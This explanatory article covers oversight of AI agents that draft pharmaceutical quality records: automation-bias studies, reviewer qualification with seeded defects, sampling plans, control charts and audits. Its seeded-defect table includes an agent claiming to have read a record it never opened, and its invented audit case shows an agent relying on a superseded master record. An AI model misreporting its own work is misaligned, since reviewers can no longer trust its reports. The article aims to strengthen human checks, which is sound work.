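An agent that looks for gaps in batch records can miss an error but can't insert one, so it is safer than an agent that drafts specifications, as long as reviewers read as much as they did before. Once they start skipping pages that the agent has passed, the firm needs better evidence that the agent is reliable.

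Draft Annex 22 contains a looser version of this trade. Under clause 3.3, if a firm does less testing of a model that provides input to a human decision, the description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibility, and the firm should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the firm should also keep records of the process. Someone may have to review or test every output according to a procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model.

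PIC/S would keep language models out of critical uses, so the two clauses would apply to agents only in less critical work, as principles that firms may consider.

Bhandari, the consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, expects the many firms tempted to replace some testing with human review to find the review harder, since most are more used to testing software than to showing that their reviewers are consistent. Drapeau similarly concludes from the two clauses that a firm with less assurance about the model needs more assurance about its reviewers.

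Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10 per cent of its drafts, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors. If the reviewers correct what they find, 2 per cent of the approved drafts still contain a serious error. An agent that errs in only 2 per cent of drafts would do equally well with no review. But if the first agent's reviewers catch only 40 per cent of its errors, 6 per cent of approved drafts contain one. A firm that has measured neither the agent's error rate nor the reviewers' catch rate can't tell how many serious errors remain in the drafts it approves.

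### How well people catch AI errors

People tend to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This bias can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated the second effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to announce certain events, which the instruments still showed correctly. Participants without the aid responded properly to 97 per cent of these events, compared with 59 per cent for participants with it. Purolea described the same reliance on an automated system to point out what needs attention when it explained that its agent had never mentioned process validation.

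Experience offers only partial protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, even though they were looking directly at the mammograms.

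*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. Half could consult advice from a language model without planted errors, and the others could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Nobody had to follow the advice. The average diagnostic score was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, so the training did not prevent the errors from lowering scores.

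The evidence is mixed on whether deadlines make automation bias worse. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct initial judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

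These studies are small, and none used quality documents, so we can't use their percentages to predict how many errors a reviewer would miss in a deviation investigation. A quality reviewer may have hours and access to every source record, which should help. But a reviewer who receives only the agent's draft is in a worse position than the radiologists, who could examine the image themselves.

### Qualifying a reviewer with seeded defects

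A firm can assess its own reviewers with methods that range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes this range in the context of the EU's AI Act. A checklist might ask whether the reviewer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and the doctors in Pakistan could probably have answered yes.

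Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers working under realistic time pressure can spot an invented reference, an unsupported cause in a deviation report, or a materially altered fact. The test also checks whether they can tell when the agent has gone beyond its intended use. Someone who passes is qualified for one system, one version and one use, and the firm reassesses the qualification when any of these changes.

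He compares this to the way sterile drug makers test their filling lines. Operators fill containers with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug while doing all their usual tasks in the usual room. The test covers the people, the equipment and the room together, so a good room cannot make up for poor technique. A reviewer's test should likewise use the same screens, records and time limits as the daily work. A score earned with access to the batch database is weak evidence of how well a reviewer checks a PDF without it.

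Manufacturers of injectable drugs already have a method for measuring how well people find defects. Inspectors check each vial for particles and cracks, and even good inspectors sometimes pass a vial that they would reject on another day. Julius Knapp, an engineer who worked on the problem from around 1980, therefore treated detection as a probability. Inspectors examine the same set of vials many times, and the share of inspections in which they reject a vial is its rejection probability. Vials with a probability of at least 70 per cent form the reject zone, those below 30 per cent form the accept zone, and the rest form a grey zone. The average probability in the reject zone measures how well the inspection works. A new inspection method, such as a machine, must achieve at least the same average as the existing method without rejecting more good vials.

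The method needs changes for documents because a reader remembers a report, whereas an inspector can examine the same vial ten times without recognising it. Instead of reusing one report, the firm can plant several different examples of each kind of defect and calculate the probability that a reviewer detects that kind.

In an invented example, a firm prepares ten draft investigations and plants one defect of each of six kinds in every draft. Experienced reviewers read them first to provide the baseline, and then a new reviewer reads all ten.

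| Seeded defect | Found by experienced reviewers | Found by new reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing second signature | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Reference to a procedure that does not exist | 90% | 8 of 10 |
| Yield limit from a superseded record | 80% | 8 of 10 |
| Root cause stated without evidence | 70% | 2 of 10 |
| Claim to have read a record the agent never opened | 50% | 4 of 10 |
| Altered time in an equipment log | 20% | 3 of 10 |

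The first four kinds are in the reject zone. The experienced reviewers found an average of 85 per cent of them:

(100 + 90 + 80 + 70) / 4 = 85.

The new reviewer found 28 of 40, or 70 per cent, so she does not qualify. Almost all of the shortfall comes from unsupported root causes. If she were as good at finding these as her colleagues, she would have less than a one in 500 chance of finding two or fewer out of ten. Her finding eight false references instead of nine could easily be chance. The firm could train her on root causes and test her again with new drafts, or let her review only documents that do not assign a cause.

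It also has to count how many sound statements she challenges. A reviewer who questioned everything would find all 60 defects and be useless.

The defects in the last two rows need a different response from the one used for vials in Knapp's method. If trained inspectors rarely notice a particle, a manufacturer may reasonably treat the vial as acceptable. But an altered time in an equipment log can hide the cause of a deviation even when it is hard to notice. When experienced people miss a kind of defect half the time or more, better training is unlikely to be enough, so a firm can also use the test to find checks it should not leave to people. For the defects in these two rows, a program could compare the times in the report with those in the source system, and the claimed records with the execution log.

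Test scores can overstate how well reviewers catch defects in real drafts, because the test drafts contain so many. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent. Reading a report is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 80 sound drafts in a row may also stop expecting defects, while one who finds three on the first page of a test draft knows to keep looking.

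A firm can reduce this problem by planting fewer defects across more drafts and including some drafts without defects, though the test then takes longer. It also has to replace the planted defects as the agent changes, because a reviewer who qualified on the old errors may not notice new ones. For example, a new model might stop inventing procedures and start citing real ones that don't support the claim.

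Even a well-qualified reviewer can judge only the work she is shown, and some errors become visible only when someone compares many outputs. This was the case when Bhandari's client consistently rated the packaging site's deviations too low.

### Whether full review cancels the time saved

The main practical objection to human review is the work it requires. In its comments on draft Annex 22, ISPE warned that requiring people to review or test every output could discourage the use of machine learning. It wanted the level of review to depend on the risk of the process and on how well the firm had tested the model.

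A hypothetical example shows how serious the objection can be. Suppose an investigator needs 8 hours for a deviation and the quality unit needs another 2 to review the report, for a total of 10. If an agent writes the draft and it contains 40 claims, the investigator takes 9 minutes to find and read the source for each claim, or 6 hours in all, and spends another hour looking for facts the draft leaves out. The quality unit's 2 hours bring the total to 9, so the agent saves one hour, which a single serious correction could use up.

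The quality unit's 2 hours should not count against the agent, because part 211 requires that review no matter who writes the report. Only the additional checking should count, and there are two main ways to reduce it.

One option is to review in proportion to risk. Section 211.22(c) makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects the drug, so all of these need review, but reviewers can vary how deeply they check. A change to the headings of a cleaning procedure takes a few minutes to review, while a change to its rinse time requires someone to look at the cleaning data. Occasional checks may be enough for an internal summary that nobody uses to make a decision.

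It is difficult to decide which outputs carry the risk. ISPE suggests automated monitoring that sends anomalies above a set threshold to experts. This works for errors that look unusual, but the wrong ratings at Bhandari's client all looked plausible. If the client had sent only high-rated deviations to a person, nobody would have reviewed the ones its tool had rated too low. A firm should therefore base the level of review on facts that the agent did not supply, such as the product, the equipment and the step at which the deviation occurred.

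The other way is to make checking faster by linking the report to its evidence. Köllisch, interviewed in Pharmaceutical Online, recommends audit records that link an AI system's responses to the original source material. If each of the 40 claims links to the exact page or database entry, the investigator might need 3 minutes per claim instead of 9. Checking all 40 then takes 2 hours, and the search for missing facts still takes one. The total, including the quality unit's review, falls from 9 hours to 5, which is half the original time.

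An agent can link to a genuine record that does not support its claim, and a report full of references may look so thorough that reviewers stop opening them. Links also cannot show reviewers what the agent left out, so the calculation still includes the hour for missing facts. A firm can measure these effects by giving reviewers drafts with the same seeded defects, with and without links, and recording how long they take and what share of the defects they find. If reviewers finish sooner with links but find fewer defects, they saved part of that time by skipping checks.

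## Sampling, trending and audit while the agent is in use

In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes a client that used an AI tool to propose risk classes for deviations, which people then approved. The tool read the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a class and the content of the CAPA. Each proposal looked reasonable to its approver. Bhandari and the client found the fault only in a periodic review, when they compared several months of classifications by site and saw that the packaging site had no deviations rated high.

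Once an agent is in use, a firm needs checks across many records and a way to find out how well its reviewers and checks are working.

### What a clean sample is worth

Drug makers accept or reject batches on the basis of samples, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires their criteria to include statistical levels for acceptance or rejection. A quality unit can use acceptance sampling in a similar way to check an agent's records. Each month it rechecks a sample of the records that reviewers have approved against the source data, and accepts the month's work if it finds no more than a set number of errors, which can be zero. This supplements the unit's ordinary review by measuring the errors that review misses.

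If a share p of the records is wrong, and the person rechecking them finds a share s of the errors, the chance that a sample of n records passes with no errors found is

(1 − ps)^n.

When s is 1, this is the zero-failure formula from validation. If 2 per cent of the records are wrong, a sample of 100 passes 13 per cent of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). If the person rechecking catches only 70 per cent of errors, the sample passes 24 per cent of the time (0.986^100 ≈ 0.24). She would have to recheck 144 records to bring that back down to 13 per cent.

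The operating curve of a sampling plan plots this chance against the true error rate. The table gives points on three such curves, all for samples of 100 records.

| Records that are wrong | No errors allowed, all caught | No errors allowed, 70% caught | One error allowed, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 70% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% | 50% | 74% |
| 2% | 13% | 24% | 40% |
| 3% | 5% | 12% | 19% |
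| 5% | Under 1% | 3% | 4% |

If a firm can tolerate an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the strictest plan would still reject 39 per cent of months with that rate. Allowing one error in the sample cuts this to 9 per cent, but 40 per cent of months with a 2 per cent error rate would then pass. Only a larger sample improves both figures. Checking 300 records and allowing up to three errors would reject 7 per cent of months with a 0.5 per cent error rate and pass 15 per cent of months with a 2 per cent error rate.

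The firm should choose its sampling plan before it sees any results, and decide what it will do if a sample fails. In manufacturing, the usual response is to inspect the whole lot, which here means rechecking every record from that month.

The formula also assumes that the person rechecking misses errors only by chance. If that person uses the same superseded master record as the agent, s is zero for errors that come from the record, and those errors never cause a sample to fail, however large it is.

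### Random and targeted samples

If a firm's agent writes 2,000 investigations a year and 20 of them are about critical deviations, a random sample of 100 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of the 20. With such a sample, the firm would know roughly how often the agent's ordinary work is wrong, but nothing about the cases that could do the most harm.

Sampling only high-risk records gives no estimate of the overall error rate, and it finds errors only where someone already expects them.

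The firm can combine the two by rechecking all 20 critical investigations and a random 80 of the others, but it has to keep the results separate. If it finds two errors among the critical investigations and one among the 80, the total is 3 in 100. But 3 per cent is a bad estimate for the year's work, because critical cases make up a fifth of the sample and only 1 per cent of the year's investigations. One error in 80 suggests about 25 errors in the other 1,980 investigations. Adding the two critical ones gives 27 in 2,000, or 1.3 per cent. This estimate is still rough, because one error in a sample of 80 is compatible with a true rate of almost 7 per cent.

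A random sample will miss any record left off the list it is drawn from. The quality unit should draw the sample from the deviation system's own list, after the reviewers have signed, so that neither the reviewers nor the people who run the agent know in advance which records will be rechecked.

### Following trends

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would have firms regularly monitor a model's performance and whether the data it receives still fall within its intended use. The draft does not prescribe a statistical method. Factories have long monitored performance with control charts, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s to separate real changes in a process from ordinary variation.

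One figure to chart is the override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers change. If the long-run rate is p and reviewers see n proposals a month, the chart's limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 300 classifications a month and an override rate of 9 per cent, the control limits are about 4 and 14 per cent. A month outside them is unlikely to be chance, so someone should look for a cause. A slow change can stay inside the limits for a long time, so users of control charts also react to runs. Eight months in a row below the average would happen by chance about once in 256 times. The firm should calculate the average from a period when it knows the process worked, and keep it fixed. If it recalculates the average every month, a slow decline will move the limits too.

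Small groups give weak signals. At a site with 30 classifications a month, the lower limit would be below zero, so a month with no overrides would not count as unusual.

The same arithmetic applies to the comparison that exposed the classifier. If 10 per cent of a firm's deviations are high-risk, a site with 30 deviations has about a 4 per cent chance of having no high ratings by luck (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). Across 12 sites of this size, the chance that at least one has none is about 40 per cent. With 60 deviations per site, that chance falls to about 2 per cent, which is one reason to wait for a few months of results before drawing conclusions.

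A packaging site may also have fewer serious deviations than a sterile plant. To help settle this, the firm can check how often people rated that site's deviations high before it had the tool, and have experienced staff classify some recent ones without seeing the tool's answers. For an agent, the firm could also compare results across products, shifts, languages and the staff who assign the tasks.

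### Changes in what the agent receives

Monitoring the inputs can reveal a problem before any output is wrong. The client could have found its problem on the first day, because the model's training data included nothing from the packaging site. The client's change control now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site outside the training data. Software could enforce a rule like this by rejecting deviations from any site not on the approved list.

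Gradual changes, known as drift, need a measure. One that banks use for credit models is the population stability index, which adds up

(a − e) × ln(a / e)

over all categories of input, where e is a category's share during validation and a is its share now. If 5 per cent of deviation forms had scanned attachments during validation and 25 per cent do now, the index is 0.37. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change. The agent may still read the scans perfectly well, so the index is only a reason to test it on forms with scans.

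An agent's activity can also provide warning signs, such as the share of its tool calls that fail or the number of records it opens per investigation. If the agent used to open twelve records for a yield investigation and now opens five, someone reviewing a single draft is unlikely to notice the drop.

### When reviewers change less

A falling override rate may mean that the agent now makes fewer errors or that reviewers have stopped checking its proposals. The table shows how either could produce the same fall, from 9 to 3 per cent, in an invented example that assumes reviewers change only proposals that are wrong.

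| | Before | Agent improved | Review weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Override rate | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 6% | 2% | 12% |

Of these figures, the firm's daily records show only the override rate. The firm can estimate the catch rate in the second row by mixing seeded defects into normal work, a technique also used to qualify reviewers. If reviewers find 30 of 50 seeded defects, they are still catching about 60 per cent, and the agent has probably improved. If they find 10, the review has weakened. Dividing the override rate by the catch rate then gives an estimate of the agent's real error rate.

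Airports test their security screeners with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and, after the screener responds, tells them the image was a test. A regulated firm that tests its reviewers with planted defects risks leaving one in a real record. The firm should plant defects only in copies, keep a list of them that the reviewers cannot see, and have the system stop each copy before it reaches the batch file, whether or not the reviewer found the defect.

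Seeded defects measure how well reviewers find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Rechecking a random sample of approved records covers the unexpected kinds and shows how often reviewers change a correct proposal. The firm can also track signs that are easier to collect, such as how many of the linked sources reviewers open and how long they spend on each draft, since four minutes is too short to check a 40-claim report.

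An override rate alone would therefore be poor evidence of the consistent reviewer performance that the draft Annex 22 wants firms to monitor.

### Who may audit the agent

The people who run the process produce the samples and charts, so someone else has to examine whether the sampling and charting work. PIC/S's draft of Annex 11 would require internal audits as part of the quality system that covers computerised systems.

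Medical device makers follow the quality standard ISO 13485. According to Greenlight Guru's *Internal audit checklist for medical device companies*, the standard's clause on internal audits bars auditors from auditing their own work and requires managers of the audited area to make sure that corrections happen without undue delay. A programme fails the clause if nobody acts on its reports, even if every audit happens on schedule.

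The US rules for laboratory studies done before a drug reaches human trials are stricter. Section 58.35, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a quality assurance unit that is "entirely separate from and independent of" the staff who direct and conduct the study. The separation applies to each study, so someone who works on one study may audit another. The unit must check that the final report accurately describes the methods and that the results reflect the raw data, which is much the same task as auditing an agent's reports. It also signs a statement of when it inspected the study.

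ISO 19011, the international guidance on auditing, is more flexible. Under its 2018 edition, auditors should be independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable, and free from bias in all cases. A new edition appeared on 27 May 2026 with guidance updated for remote audits, digital systems and AI, as the food-testing company FSNS describes in *Remote Audits, AI, and Risk Take Center Stage in ISO 19011:2026*.

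In the yield investigation, these rules would exclude Meyer, who assigned the work; Osei, who reviewed it; and the engineers who wrote the agent's instructions. They would probably also exclude anyone else in the quality unit who approves the agent's drafts. An audit of an agent-supported process is partly an audit of the quality unit's approvals, although drug makers tend to think of the unit as the independent party. A colleague from another site would be a better auditor. The auditor may use a second agent to search the logs, as long as the team that runs the first agent did not set up the second.

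### Following records back to their source

In an invented example, an auditor visits the same firm in September and searches the deviation system for every investigation that the account DEV-AGENT-02 has written to since January. She finds 240, but the department had given her a list of only 231. In the other nine, staff had thrown away the agent's draft and written the report themselves. She reads these nine first because they show where the agent fails.

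She then chooses 10 investigations that could have affected released batches and 20 at random. *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), says internal audits should cover all areas and shifts, and should be more frequent where earlier results justify it. An agent can run at any hour, so she makes sure to include drafts from nights and weekends, when fewer experienced reviewers are at work.

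For each investigation, she checks the claims that matter most for the batch against the source systems. One report concerns a press that stopped for 20 minutes. The agent concluded that the stop did no harm, partly because the batch's yield of 96.2 per cent was "within limits". The approved master record, M-118 version 7, has a lower limit of 97 per cent. The execution log shows that the agent opened only version 6, where the limit was 95 per cent. The report cites "M-118" without a version number, so it is consistent with the log but wrong about the yield.

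She also starts from the production system, where she lists all batches with yields outside the approved limits and looks for an investigation of each yield. The batch at 96.2 per cent has none. This search would have found the problem even if the agent had never reported the yield.

Next she interviews the reviewer and asks him to repeat his check while she watches. He clicks the link in the draft, version 6 opens, and the limit matches. He had followed the procedure, which told him to open the cited source. If she had only asked whether he checked the limit, he would truthfully have said yes. An interview is only one person's account, so she compares it with the document system's access log.

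She also asks what happens when he rejects a draft. If he has to write the whole report himself by the same deadline, he has a strong reason to approve doubtful drafts, so the firm's low override rate means less than it seems to.

### Auditing the model supplier

A firm can't audit everything about an agent at its own site. When a firm relies on a supplier to test or operate a system, the draft of Annex 11 would require an audit or a thorough assessment of the supplier, in proportion to the risk. Contracts would have to set the conditions for such audits, provide for the supplier's support during regulatory inspections, and include an exit strategy that leaves the firm in control of its data. The firm would also need to be able to access and explain the relevant documents at its own facility.

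A large AI developer is unlikely to let every drug maker inspect how it trains its models, and such an inspection would not be very useful anyway. A drug maker gains more from checking a few specific commitments, such as how much notice the developer gives before it changes or withdraws a model, how long it keeps logs, whether it trains on customers' records, and how quickly it tells customers about faults. The drug maker can test some of these itself, for example by requesting a log from 11 months ago.

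Weak control of suppliers is already a common finding. RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* reports that outsourcing problems ranked second to risk management among inspectors' observations in the first US device inspections under a new quality regulation, between February and mid-April 2026. These findings cover suppliers of all kinds, not AI developers in particular.

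### How far back to look

The auditor has found one wrong limit in 30 investigations, and the firm now has to find out how many others there are. The search should go back to when the cause began rather than to the last audit, because the fault may have started before that audit or long after it.

The cause is a change to the agent's tools. Since version 9 went live in April, the document search has returned superseded versions along with approved ones. There was an early sign of this fault in investigation D-412, where the agent used version 6 of a document and then corrected itself after finding version 7, but nobody followed it up. To test this explanation, the firm checks some investigations from before April, which should be free of the error.

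It then searches the execution logs since April for every superseded document the agent opened. The search covers all products because nothing about the fault is specific to M-118. The agent opened such a document in 23 investigations and used a figure from it in nine reports. In three of these, the outdated figure changed a conclusion, and two of the three batches are already on the market. The firm now has to investigate all three yields as it should have at first, along with any other batches the same loss of powder could have affected. If this leads to a recall, part 211 requires the firm to notify its responsible officials in writing unless they are already involved.

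This search takes a day or two if the firm has kept its logs and version history. Many firms may not have the version history. TGA's *Computerised Systems* (2025), a presentation on inspection findings, lists missing software version histories and unidentified validation status among the common problems. Without these records, the firm could not tell that the fault began in April and would have to recheck every investigation back to the last check that would have revealed it. A clean sample of 100 records in June would not be enough, because it had at least a 37 per cent chance of missing an error that affected one record in a hundred.

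Frequent sampling shortens the time it takes to find a fault. If a firm rechecks 20 records a week and catches 70 per cent of the errors in them, it has a 51 per cent chance each week of finding a fault that affects 5 per cent of records, and would take about two weeks on average to find it. Finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of records would take nearly eight weeks on average. If the recheck cannot detect a fault at all, the fault would continue until somebody changes the recheck method.

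### Correcting the fault and testing the next version

The draft of Annex 11 would require firms to investigate the root cause and product impact of significant deviations in the operation of a computerised system, and to verify that the CAPA worked. Correcting the three reports leaves the fault in place. Adding "use only approved documents" to the agent's instructions would help somewhat, but the agent could still receive the wrong version. Changing the search tool to return only approved documents is safer, as is having reviewers open the master record from the document system instead of the agent's link. The firm can test the search tool by requesting a superseded record, and the reviewers' check by planting an outdated limit in a copy of a draft.

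The repair is a change, so the firm has to decide whether to retest the agent. For a new search tool, a small set of test cases about document versions may be enough. A new language model affects everything the agent does, so the firm would have to repeat most of the validation.

Once the model changes, the old control limits and clean samples also describe a different agent. For a time, the firm could run the old and new versions on the same deviations and have an investigator examine every disagreement. It could also recheck a larger share of records for the first months and reduce that share as results accumulate.

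Several small changes can matter more together than any of them did alone. In one quarter, a firm might shorten the agent's instructions, connect another database and accept a minor model update, and reasonably decide each time not to retest. Under the draft of Annex 11, periodic reviews would assess the combined effect of such changes and compare the system with its recorded configuration to find undocumented ones. The firm would set their frequency according to risk. If the agent's supplier updates the model every few months, a yearly review could cover three or four different models.

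### How inspectorates are preparing

Inspectors will have to judge these arrangements, and most have little experience with AI agents. At its meeting in Istanbul on 2 and 3 November 2026, the PIC/S Committee supported setting up an expert circle on AI, as GMP Publishing reported. Expert circles are groups of inspectors from different countries who train colleagues and develop common approaches. The PIC/S circle on computerised systems has trained inspectors since 2002, so the new group can build on that work.

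A seminar for regulators on digital transformation in manufacturing was due to follow the Committee's meeting. The Committee also adopted a revised founding document, which PIC/S says strengthens its inspectors' academy and makes inspectors' qualification more consistent. gov.pl's *Poland at the PIC/S forum* reports that around 160 inspectors from nearly 50 agencies attended an earlier seminar on advanced technologies, including AI.

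Inspectors of drug safety monitoring, which covers side effects reported after a drug is on sale, began earlier, with an expert circle that dates from 2023. PIC/S's *Expert Circle on Good Pharmacovigilance Practices* describes the circle's working group on AI and machine learning, whose task is to hold a training meeting on how to inspect these systems.

Inspectors' access to a firm's own audit reports depends on the product. Since 2 February 2026, FDA has been allowed to read device makers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which its previous rules exempted, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions*. Investigators will specifically request these records in baseline and pre-approval inspections. In other inspections, they will decide whether to request them based on what they find, as FDA Law Blog's *Another QMSR Town Hall* explains.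 If they see problems in a device's design, for instance, they may look at how the firm's audits assessed design.

*A QMSR State of Mind* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) points out that FDA still listed its older policy on internal quality audits as current the day after the device rule took effect. Under that policy, FDA does not review or copy the audit reports during routine inspections. Part 211 has not changed in the same way, so a drug maker can still expect some privacy for its audit reports, which makes it easier for an auditor to write frankly that reviewers approve drafts they have not read. That privacy does not cover what the audit finds about particular batches. The firm must record its investigation of the three low yields, and an inspector may read and copy that record.
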